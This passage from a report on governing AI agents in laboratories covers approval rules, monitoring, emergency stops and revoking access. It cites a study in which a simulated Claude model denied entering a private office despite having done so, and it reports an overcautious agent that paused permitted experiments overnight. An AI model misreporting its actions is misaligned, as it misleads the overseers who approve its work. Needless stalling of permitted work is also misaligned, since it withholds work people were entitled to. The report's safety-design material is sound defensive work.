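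A label for an agent's overall autonomy does not answer these questions. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four levels by the largest feedback loop they can complete without mandatory human involvement. At level 3, this loop includes physical experiments. The scale is useful for comparing systems, but two agents at level 3 could have quite different authority over samples. The paper also notes that the field lacks a shared governance boundary.

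### Three pilots, three arrangements

Three of the early MHS pilots divided authority in different ways.

The agent at Carnegie Mellon University could act on its own judgement, and it threw away a plate and repeated its experiment. It was measuring a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with concentration. The first curve flattened at high concentrations, and its R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was below 0.9. After the agent cut the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, the second curve fitted well.

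The agent stayed within its authority, and the stakes were low because the team used a dye in place of a real drug candidate. elmerdata.ai reasonably objects that the published account does not explain how the team set limits on which parameters the agent could vary, what it could use up, and when it would have had to ask for approval. With the same permission, an agent working on a plate of patient samples could throw away irreplaceable material.

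At the University of Washington, an agent monitored a qPCR, a reaction that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling while an instrument tracks the amount. According to Anthropic's summary, the agent halts the procedure at the right moment. In elmerdata.ai's fuller account, the agent first asks the researcher whether to stop or continue, and if told to stop, it ends the reaction and holds the sample at 4 °C.

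Under this arrangement, the agent does the tedious work and a person makes the irreversible decision, so somebody must be available to answer. The laboratory therefore has to decide in advance whether the cycles continue or stop if the researcher is asleep. Extra cycles may spoil the DNA for later use, but stopping too early may leave too little of it.

QuEra's agent often stopped to wait for confirmation before any action it judged even slightly risky. Some experiments stayed paused all night because nobody was there to reply. noze quotes the team's view that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". QuEra's *Holding the Light* stresses the successful overnight work and does not mention the pauses, so a reader of that post alone would underestimate the delays.

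QuEra describes human supervision that approval requests cannot replace. People set the scope, reviewed the work and decided what counted as proof. The laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov stopped the agent more than once before it spent effort on ideas that looked right but were wrong. Those ideas may not have looked risky to the agent, so it might never have asked for approval.

### Who should decide when to ask

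At QuEra, the agent paused based on its own sense of risk, and it asked too often. There is good evidence that a model can also fail to recognise danger. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

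The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out failures and set them in simulated everyday settings, so the numbers do not predict error rates in a laboratory. But the same kind of failure matters there. An agent that does not realise a toddler is asking for a knife will not request approval to hand it over, and an agent that thinks a capped flask is open will have no reason to ask before heating it.

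In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office despite knowing or suspecting that it had. A person who relies only on an agent's description may therefore approve an action that differs from the one described. The approval request should show the exact command, a reading or image that did not pass through the agent, what the action will use up, and what will happen if the approver refuses.

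QLab reports a related weakness in the trapped-ion work. The agent needed human help mainly when it had to think about a problem differently, and only rarely because it lacked knowledge. Fixed rules should therefore set when human approval is compulsory, and the agent should be free to ask for it more often. A scheduled review, say after every ten rounds of experiments, would also catch a run that has drifted without crossing any limit.

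### Approval fatigue and delay

Requiring human approval for every action is no safer. Suppose a researcher can spend 30 minutes a day on approvals. If the agent sends six requests, each gets five minutes. If it sends 200, each gets nine seconds, which is enough to read a temperature but not to consider whether a vessel is sealed. The researcher is also less likely to notice a harmful request after approving many harmless ones. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software. In studies, doctors overrode between about half and nearly all of the drug safety alerts, often with good reason.

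Slow approval also causes problems. An agent that requests approval at 11 p.m. and gets an answer at 8 a.m. loses nine hours, and some samples will not survive the wait. Staff who find the laboratory idle every morning may, out of frustration, give the agent broader permissions than they otherwise would.

elmerdata.ai proposes to approve a defined procedure and a budget in advance, then ask a person only about meaningful departures. This is probably the best compromise, though it moves the hard work to the afternoon before the run, when the team has to decide what counts as a departure. Three practical measures make it easier:

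- Put the questions before the step that cannot wait. An agent should ask about adding a reactive chemical while the chemical is still in its bottle.
- Let other approved work continue while one request is pending.
- Give every request a default for when nobody answers. For most requests this should be "no", followed by a tested routine that leaves the equipment safe.

Changing the equipment can remove the need for human approval. At Carnegie Mellon, discarding the rejected plate was the only step nobody could undo. If the arm had put the plate on a shelf instead, the agent could have continued and a person could have examined the plate in the morning.

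The table below is a sample for an agent that works at the bench overnight and also measures dose-response curves. The numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of action | Pre-approved | Needs a person | Forbidden to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Temperatures, stock levels, its own run's log | Data from another team's experiment | Stored credentials, the map of worst-case attacks |
| Operating | Heating listed open flasks to 60 °C or less; starting the tested safe-stop routine | A new container or chemical; restarting after an unexplained stop | Heating a sealed vessel; moving the arm with the guard open; resetting a cutout |
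| Spending | Three fresh plates a night; one retry per well | More plates; any use of an irreplaceable sample | Throwing away original samples |
| Changing the experiment | A top concentration from 50 to 200 micrograms per millilitre | A value outside that range; a new rule for rejecting data | Deleting or overwriting results |
| Changing authority | Giving up a permission it no longer needs | Nothing | Creating accounts, raising limits, approving its own requests |

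Under these rules, the Carnegie Mellon agent could have repeated its experiment without waking anyone to approve it, as long as it kept the first plate and both sets of data. The agent should have no tool or connection for any action in the "forbidden" column.

A laboratory might require two people to approve a few actions, such as using the last of an irreplaceable sample, but nobody should need approval to stop a machine that is about to hurt someone. Part 3-3 of IEC 62443 requires two-person approval only at security level 4 and warns against it where someone must respond at once to prevent harm.

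The laboratory should also record who grants and revokes these permissions, who reviews deviations and who may interrupt a run. elmerdata.ai's test is whether these people are named before the run starts. For a night run, at least one of them should have agreed to answer the phone.

### Guidance for operational technology

No major rule was written for AI agents in research laboratories. The nearest official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries.

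The guidance advises organisations to understand the risks of AI before they connect it to physical processes, and emphasises governance and clear processes for human involvement. The risks CISA names include process models that become less accurate over time and bypassed safety processes. Both can occur in a laboratory. A simulation of the example heater becomes wrong when someone wraps the sample in insulation, and the researcher who edited an approved campaign to allow 30 injections meant well but bypassed a safety process.

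This is non-binding advice for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It is not written for most research laboratories, but a laboratory could reasonably adopt it because the equipment and the failures are similar.

### Laws on equipment

The binding rules mostly apply to whoever makes or sells the equipment. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

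| Rule | Status | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then | Machines built specially for research and temporary laboratory use; equipment with no moving parts |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Under its timetable, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 and most others from 11 December 2027 | Equipment a laboratory builds for itself and does not supply to others; medical devices, which have their own rules |
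| US law on connected medical devices | In force since 29 March 2023 | Instruments sold only for research |
| US policy on dangerous biological research | Replacement still in preparation on 28 July 2026 | Much privately funded work |

The EU's new machinery regulation replaces the old machinery directive on a single day, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV). Bill Murphy, writing for the Law Society of Ireland, traces the change to a 2018 European Commission review, which found that the directive needed updating for new technology. He lists robotics, cybersecurity and, more recently, AI among the reasons.

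Under the regulation, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. Control systems that affect safety must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create such a situation. Like ISO 10218, these duties would cover intrusions that endanger people but probably not those that only spoil results.

According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the laboratory exemption covers only machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A rig that a team builds for one two-year project would probably qualify, but a commercial liquid handler bolted to a bench for general use would not, at least on the Commission's reading of the same words in the old directive. Self-driving laboratories are harder to classify because they are permanent but their owners keep rebuilding them.

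Laboratories should also consider the regulation's rule on substantial modification. Someone who makes a physical or digital change that a machine's manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard and requires new guards or changes to the safety controls. Connecting an agent to an old robot arm could count as such a change, so the laboratory should first settle the question with the manufacturer in writing.

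A plain hotplate has no moving parts, so it is not machinery under the regulation. The hotplate is the most dangerous device in the worked example, and it is covered by other rules instead, mainly those on electrical safety.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products in a secure default configuration, protect them from unauthorised access and provide security updates. A built-in password like the one in the BioFlo bioreactor would probably not comply with these rules. Products sold before then are generally exempt from the design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, so laboratories will be using exempt instruments for many years.

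The reporting duties cover older products too. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This should make the absence of known attacks on laboratory instruments stronger evidence that such attacks are rare. But this law does not require a laboratory that finds an intruder in its scheduler to report it, and the manufacturer may never hear of it.

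Software that researchers share free of charge, outside any commercial activity, is generally exempt, including many of the drivers and schedulers that agents use. The exemption is sensible because few academic groups could take on a manufacturer's duties, but it leaves the laboratory responsible for checking the code.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. To get permission to sell one, a manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities, show that it can supply updates, and list the device's software components. An inspector would want the same documents for any instrument.

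Security documents are often missing for research instruments. A sequencer sold for diagnosing patients may be covered by medical device law, while a nearly identical one labelled "for research use only" is not. Where a manufacturer sells both versions, a research laboratory can ask for the clinical version's security documents, but it should confirm that both run the same software.

### Biological laboratories and the remaining gap

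Smith and colleagues, who proposed the security tiers, found no US framework specific to automated biological laboratories. The closest federal policy covered research that others could misuse to cause serious harm, and pathogens that could start a pandemic, but it was set to be replaced at the time. An executive order in May 2025 superseded the plan to introduce it. In *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, Zhang (2026) found that the revised policy was still in development on 28 July 2026.

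Even a finished policy might not cover the problem. The 2024 version applied to federally funded research and left gaps for privately funded work, which could include work at a commercial cloud laboratory. It also depended on researchers recognising that an experiment was dangerous and submitting it for review, which an intruder who takes over a harmless-looking facility will not do.

Zhang proposes a national programme that includes the security of laboratory computers and instruments, but only in the last of three stages, more than 36 months after the start. That order may suit a country that has yet to build basic biosafety oversight, but it is too slow for a laboratory that already has an agent on its network. Separate accounts and network zones also cost little compared with the containment systems in the earlier stages.

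A laboratory that falls outside these rules still has duties to its workers. EU employers must provide work equipment that staff can use safely, whoever or whatever controls it. In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA requires laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to keep a written chemical hygiene plan, which must set out which operations need the employer's approval before they begin. The requirement dates from 1990 and does not mention agents, but the plan is a natural place for a table of pre-approved and forbidden actions.

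This protection also has gaps. OSHA's rules cover employees, so they may not protect a student who is not on the payroll. Federal OSHA has no authority over state universities in states without their own approved programme, such as Texas, the site of the 2010 Texas Tech explosion. At such a university, the approvals table may be binding only as university policy, and whoever runs the laboratory has to enforce it.

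## Testing, monitoring and stopping a run

To find out whether its software enforces the table of approved and forbidden actions, a laboratory has to request forbidden actions under safe conditions. The tests should start in simulation, move to a cheap mock-up, and finish on the real equipment with harmless materials. Wattoo and colleagues tested the RABIT command check in similar stages and rated each stage as slower and riskier than the one before, but more accurate.

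| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Steps in the wrong order, values over a limit, collisions with objects on the map | Anything the simulation leaves out, such as foam or a worn gripper |
| Mock-up | Two arms in each other's way, a carried object hitting something, commands a device ignores | The precision, heat and timing of the real devices |
| Real equipment, harmless materials | Driver errors, faulty interlocks, inaccurate pipetting | Heat, gas or toxic vapour from the real chemicals |

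### What each stage reveals

Simulation takes little enough compute to run before every job. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes VERID, Google software that keeps a virtual copy of a liquid-handling bench, including the volume in each well. VERID runs every program on the copy before the robot may run it. In one test, an agent tried to lower all eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move, and the agent used seven tips instead.

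Another program passed the simulation but failed on the bench. It should have halved the concentration of a dye at each of 11 steps, but the concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. The agent suspected poor mixing. An operator then watched a side-view video of the wells and found that the tips were at the very bottom, where dense dye had settled, and that some were pressing against the floor and partly blocked. At a factor of 1.45 per step, the last well would have been about 34 times too concentrated, which would be a serious dosing error in a drug experiment. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed how they mixed the liquid, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

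Mock-ups reveal some faults that simulations miss. Wattoo and colleagues used a simulator that checked the path of a single arm but not of a vial in its gripper. On their mock-up, an arm drove a vial into the platform because RABIT did not account for the vial's length. In another test, an arm received a position it could not reach and skipped the move without reporting an error. A skipped move can cause a collision, because the arm may go straight to its next position instead of around an obstacle. When the team replayed the skipped move in the simulator, RABIT raised an alarm. A laboratory should add each fault it finds to its simulation tests, so that it can check for the fault again after every software change.

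A mock-up can also have problems that the real equipment does not. For example, the large errors in RABIT's shared coordinates came partly from the low precision of the mock-up's cheap arms.

Low-effort tests are better for choosing what to test next than for estimating how often something will fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) used images to predict how well robots would perform when something in the scene changed. The predictions ranked the changes fairly well, but the predicted success rates were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

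Someone needs to inspect the equipment before the first real run. Harvard Medical School's instructions for one liquid handler require a simulated run, then a check by eye that every plate and tip box is in place. During the real run, the operator watches to check that the robot draws up and dispenses a uniform volume.

Delley and colleagues used coloured water for their tests, and Carnegie Mellon used a dye in place of a drug candidate. Water works well for finding errors in position and volume, but it would not have produced the protein foam that misled Claude at Genentech. A laboratory that handles thick liquids should therefore also test with a harmless thick liquid. No harmless substitute will show whether a reaction overheats, so the first real reaction should be small, and a person should watch it.

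### What six successful tests show

According to noze, Carnegie Mellon's system blocked six faults before any device moved: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop.

This is a good set of tests, particularly the disconnected camera, because a badly designed system might treat a missing picture as a picture with nothing wrong in it. But six successes say little about how often the system would fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

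(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A system that fails to block about 39% of faults still has a 5% chance of passing all six trials. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a laboratory needs 59 trials without a failure. For 1% it needs 299, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. Testing a blocked command 299 times takes about 25 hours at five minutes per trial, which is feasible, but repeating a week-long experiment 299 times is not. If a trial fails and the team changes the software, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

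The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the faults the system will meet. The Carnegie Mellon team chose its six faults, and all of them were present before anything moved, so they are weak evidence about faults that occur during a move, such as a plate slipping out of the gripper. If the team tried each fault only once, the upper bound for any single type, such as rotated plates, is 95%.

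Trials also have to be independent. QuEra's laser controller failed in 5 of 700 trials, or 0.7%, which would normally give an upper bound of about 1.5%. But elmerdata.ai reports that the same condition of the test rig caused all five failures. If that condition is more common on another rig, the failure rate there could be much higher. Repeating one test 299 times on the same afternoon with the same plate has a similar weakness.

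These bounds don't apply to an attacker, who chooses the case instead of drawing it at random. Suppose a command check wrongly accepts one harmful command in 10,000. It would probably pass 299 random tests, but an attacker who found that command could send it every time. Adaptive prompt injection has defeated defences that had near-perfect test results in much the same way. A laboratory should therefore ask someone who knows the system to spend a fixed time trying to defeat it, then record what they tried as well as what worked. The trapped-ion gate's developers did part of this when they wrote scripts to bypass it.

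elmerdata.ai recommends reporting safety tests separately from ordinary tasks, each with its own number of trials. Otherwise, a laboratory that completed 490 ordinary tasks and failed all ten of its safety tests could report 98% success. The blog names four kinds of test, which a laboratory could carry out harmlessly:

- **Rejected commands:** lower the hotplate's limit to 40 °C, then have the agent's account request 41 °C with only water on the plate.
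- **Conflicting actions:** reserve an empty shaker for a technician, then have the agent try to start it.
- **Stale state:** swap two racks of empty vials after approving a job, and see whether the system notices before it labels them.
- **Revoked access:** withdraw the agent's permission while an arm is carrying a closed bottle of water.

### Logs and sensors outside the agent's control

Testing cannot cover everything an agent might do, so the laboratory also has to monitor each run. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Robey explains that shutting down at preset limits was often sufficient for older robots because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Robots that use AI respond to many more kinds of input and need several layers of protection.

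One of those layers is a log that the agent cannot change. *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset* describes an early example, which Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues built for the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia in 2022. They put a separate computer, which they call a middlebox, between the laboratory's main computer and its devices. The middlebox forwards each command, waits for the device's reply and records both. It added about 2 milliseconds per command on average, which hardly matters for arm movements that take seconds.

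Because the middlebox is close to the devices, its log records the commands they actually receive. If an outdated driver turned 60 °C into 600 °C, the agent's log would show 60 and the middlebox's would show 600. Gujarati and colleagues' system also had a second mode, in which the main computer commanded the devices directly and only sent the middlebox copies of the commands. This mode is useful for trying out the system, but an intruder on the main computer could withhold some of the copies. A middlebox also cannot record what someone does at a device's front panel or check whether a device's reply is true.

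Independent sensors can help detect false replies from equipment. A separate thermometer in the sample would reveal a heater that falsely reports 60 °C, as long as the thermometer sends its readings to a computer the agent cannot control. For robot arms, *CASPER*, by Kayan, Rana and colleagues, provides recordings from motion sensors, including accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. A laboratory could attach similar sensors to an arm and connect them to a separate computer.

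Power use is another independent source of evidence. Gujarati and colleagues found that the current in an arm's joints depended on its path, its speed and the weight it was carrying. They compared loads of 20, 500 and 1,000 grams, and none of the commands included the weight. Power readings might therefore show that an arm had failed to pick up a heavy bottle, but they would be less useful for a small vial. The readings also did not distinguish between three different solids used in the same procedure, so they would not reveal that the wrong chemical had been used.

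In these experiments, the arm's own software supplied the power readings. An intruder who controlled the arm could falsify them too, so a laboratory should use a separate meter at the socket. The laboratory also has to collect its own examples of normal power use, because readings from the arm's simulator differed considerably from the real ones.

### Detecting unusual commands

Over three months, the Hein Lab system recorded 128,785 commands of 52 types. Gujarati and colleagues treated the commands like words in a language. They counted how often each command followed the command or commands before it, then calculated each run's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it was. Perplexity is the inverse of the run's probability, adjusted for its length. If four commands in a row each had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. If one of them had a probability of only 0.01, the perplexity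 would rise to about 5.3.

The team tested this method on 25 runs that they had supervised, three of which ended with an arm crashing into another device. All three versions of the method flagged every crash. The best version, which predicted each command from the previous two, also flagged 4 of the 22 normal runs, and the worst flagged 9.

Three crashes are too few to establish a detection rate, because a method that catches only 37% of crashes would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. The false alarms would be a problem even if the method caught every crash. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 end in a crash. At the best version's false-alarm rate, the method would raise about 180 false alarms and 10 real ones, so only one alarm in 19 would be real.

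The method also analysed whole runs after they had ended, so the results do not show that an alarm would have come in time to prevent a crash. It ignored the values in the commands too, so it could not distinguish a request for 90 °C from one for 60 °C. A compromised agent could ruin a sample by changing such a value without changing the order of its commands.

Newer detectors use other signals, such as force. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) measured the forces on robot arms connecting cables and driving screws. Their detector rated a randomly chosen failure, such as a misaligned part, as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal run more than 96% of the time. This is a strong result, but it does not give the number of false alarms, which depends on how suspicious a run must look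 to set off the alarm.

Equipment also changes as it wears or warms up. *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025) tested ways to detect wind disturbances on robots that hang from cables. A simple threshold on power use detected only 29.6% of the disturbances on average and wrongly flagged about half of normal operation. A model that kept adjusting to gradual changes correctly classified 95.4% of normal operation, which still leaves nearly three minutes of false alarms per hour. Attackers might also change the equipment's behaviour slowly enough for such a model to learn it as normal.

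Camera-based anomaly detectors can miss obvious events. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a detector trained on 3,700 images, with another 692 used to choose its alarm threshold. It still failed to flag a collision between a robot and a door handle.

A laboratory choosing a detector should therefore ask for several error rates, measured on equipment like its own. *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories* (2025) defines three useful ones: the share of normal cases that raise a false alarm, the share of real anomalies the detector misses, and the share of cases where it cannot decide. The severity of the missed cases also matters. *LabRobFail* notes that earlier tests mostly measured whether a detector noticed a failure or could place it in a broad category, not how severe it was.

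At present, these detectors are better suited to prompting a check of a run than to cutting its power. An uncertain alarm could pause the run at the next safe point and send a picture to a person, but a reading above a fixed temperature limit should turn off the heater immediately.

### Emergency stops and controlled stops

An emergency stop halts a machine as quickly as possible, usually by cutting power to its motors, either immediately or once they have braked. A controlled stop first takes the equipment through a short sequence that leaves it safe. Harvard Medical School instructs operators to press the red button if anything goes wrong, or to click "Pause" if the problem is not urgent.

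If an arm freezes while holding an open flask of volatile solvent, the solvent keeps evaporating, possibly outside the fume hood, and someone who comes to investigate may walk into the vapour.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends defining an approved way out of each action, since stopping halfway can create its own risks. For an arm that carries solvent to a reaction, the list might be:

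| When the stop comes | Approved way to stop |
|---|---|
| The arm is empty | Stop where it is |
| The arm is carrying an open flask | Put the flask in the nearest ventilated holder, then stop |
| The arm is pouring | Turn the flask upright, put it in the holder, then stop |
| The reaction is producing heat | Stop adding reagent and turn off the heater, but keep cooling and stirring |
| A person is in the arm's path | Emergency stop, whatever the arm is holding |

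A fixed program that the agent cannot edit should carry out the controlled stops. These stops still depend on working software and sensors, so the emergency stop has to remain available in case a controlled stop goes wrong.

Both kinds of stop need regular tests. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes an accident in May 2019. Someone had changed an automated vehicle's software so that it could enter an area it had previously avoided, and the vehicle pinned a worker there between two pallets of tiles. A colleague tried to use the vehicle's emergency stop, but it failed. A laboratory should press every emergency stop button on a schedule and after any change to where a robot can go.

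### Revoking access during a run

An agent can lose its permission while the equipment is working normally, for example because staff suspect prompt injection. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe but unauthorised. Once permission is lost, the equipment needs to finish in a safe state without taking further instructions from the agent.

Disabling the agent's account may not stop the run, because scripts the agent has already started can keep running. If the scheduler rejects the agent's commands within five seconds but a script on an instrument's computer runs for another ten minutes, the laboratory has taken ten minutes to revoke access. Staff need a single procedure that blocks new commands, holds queued jobs, and ends running scripts through an approved stop, while leaving the cooling and the independent sensors on.

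Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing this by withdrawing permission at random points and recording how long the change takes to reach the actuator, the part that moves or heats. Random tests may miss the most dangerous moments. If an arm takes one second to close its gripper during a ten-minute run, 59 random tests have about a 9% chance of including that second. The laboratory should also withdraw permission at each moment when something could fall, spill or overheat.

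### Preserving evidence and restarting

Once nobody is in danger, staff should save the evidence before they reset anything. At the smaller Polish heating plant, resetting the controllers erased their logs. elmerdata.ai warns that a transcript of an agent's conversation is not evidence of what the instruments did. Its list of records to keep includes the approved design, what was actually carried out, sample identities, calibration, software and driver versions, changed parameters, failures and approvals. A laboratory should also keep the text the agent read, the agent's rejected requests, and readings from the independent sensors.

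These records are much easier to use if their clocks agree. VERID links each line of a program to the commands it produced, the recorded state of the bench and the matching video. An investigator can then trace an odd measurement back to the moment the pipette drew up the liquid.

The same records can help a laboratory resume a run. When a communication failure interrupted one of the VERID tests during the fourth dye, the system continued from that point instead of repeating the first three. This works well after a lost connection. After an intrusion, staff should instead check the bench by eye and rebuild the record from what they find, because the intruder may have altered the saved state.

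Restarting equipment can also be dangerous. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who adjusted a sensor in March 2018, then asked for the robots to be restarted to check that the problem was fixed. The worker watched two normal cycles, entered one robot's area during the third, and died when the robot moved down. Laboratory staff should check a repair from outside the guard, and an interlock should stop the arm if anyone enters.

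Staff should check the samples as carefully as the machines. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes monitoring software for liquid handlers, warns that a run can fail without producing an error, and that its bad data then affect later models and experiments. Staff should set aside every sample processed since the last reliable check and measure a control sample with a known result. If the agent has already used suspect results to plan new experiments, staff should remove those results and redo the plan.

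### A harmless overheating alarm

Suppose an agent is keeping an open beaker of water at 60 °C overnight in a trial run, while a robot arm moves closed bottles of coloured water. The hotplate's sensor slips out of the water into the cooler air, so the hotplate keeps heating. A second thermometer, connected to a separate alarm, is still in the water. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens |
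|---|---|
| 02:07 | The two sensors agree for the last time, at 60 °C |
| 02:10:00 | The second thermometer reaches 70 °C while the hotplate's sensor reads 41 °C. The alarm cuts the hotplate's heating power without waiting for the agent |
| 02:10:05 | The scheduler blocks new commands from the agent and holds the queue. The alarm system phones the person on call |
| 02:10:15 | The arm puts its bottle in the nearest rack and stops |
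| 02:13 | The water peaks at 76 °C, because the plate was still hot, and begins to cool |
| 02:15 | The person on call checks the camera and the second thermometer, confirms that the temperature is falling, and leaves everything stopped |
| 02:20 | The person saves the logs, the video and the text the agent had read |
| 08:30 | A technician photographs the bench before touching it and finds the sensor hanging outside the beaker |
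| 09:00 | A colleague compares the logs. The agent requested 60 °C throughout, the middlebox recorded the same value, and nobody had changed a limit |
| 09:30 | The technician secures the sensor and repeats the heating step with fresh water, then lowers the alarm threshold briefly to confirm that it still cuts the power |
| 10:30 | The person responsible for the run approves a restart and marks all results since 02:07 as invalid |

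The agent had done nothing wrong, but blocking it was still sensible because nobody could know that at 02:10. If the middlebox had recorded a request for 90 °C, or the agent had tried another route after losing its permission, the technician's repair would not have been enough to justify a restart. The laboratory would have had to keep the agent disconnected, replace its credentials and look for the cause in the text it had read.
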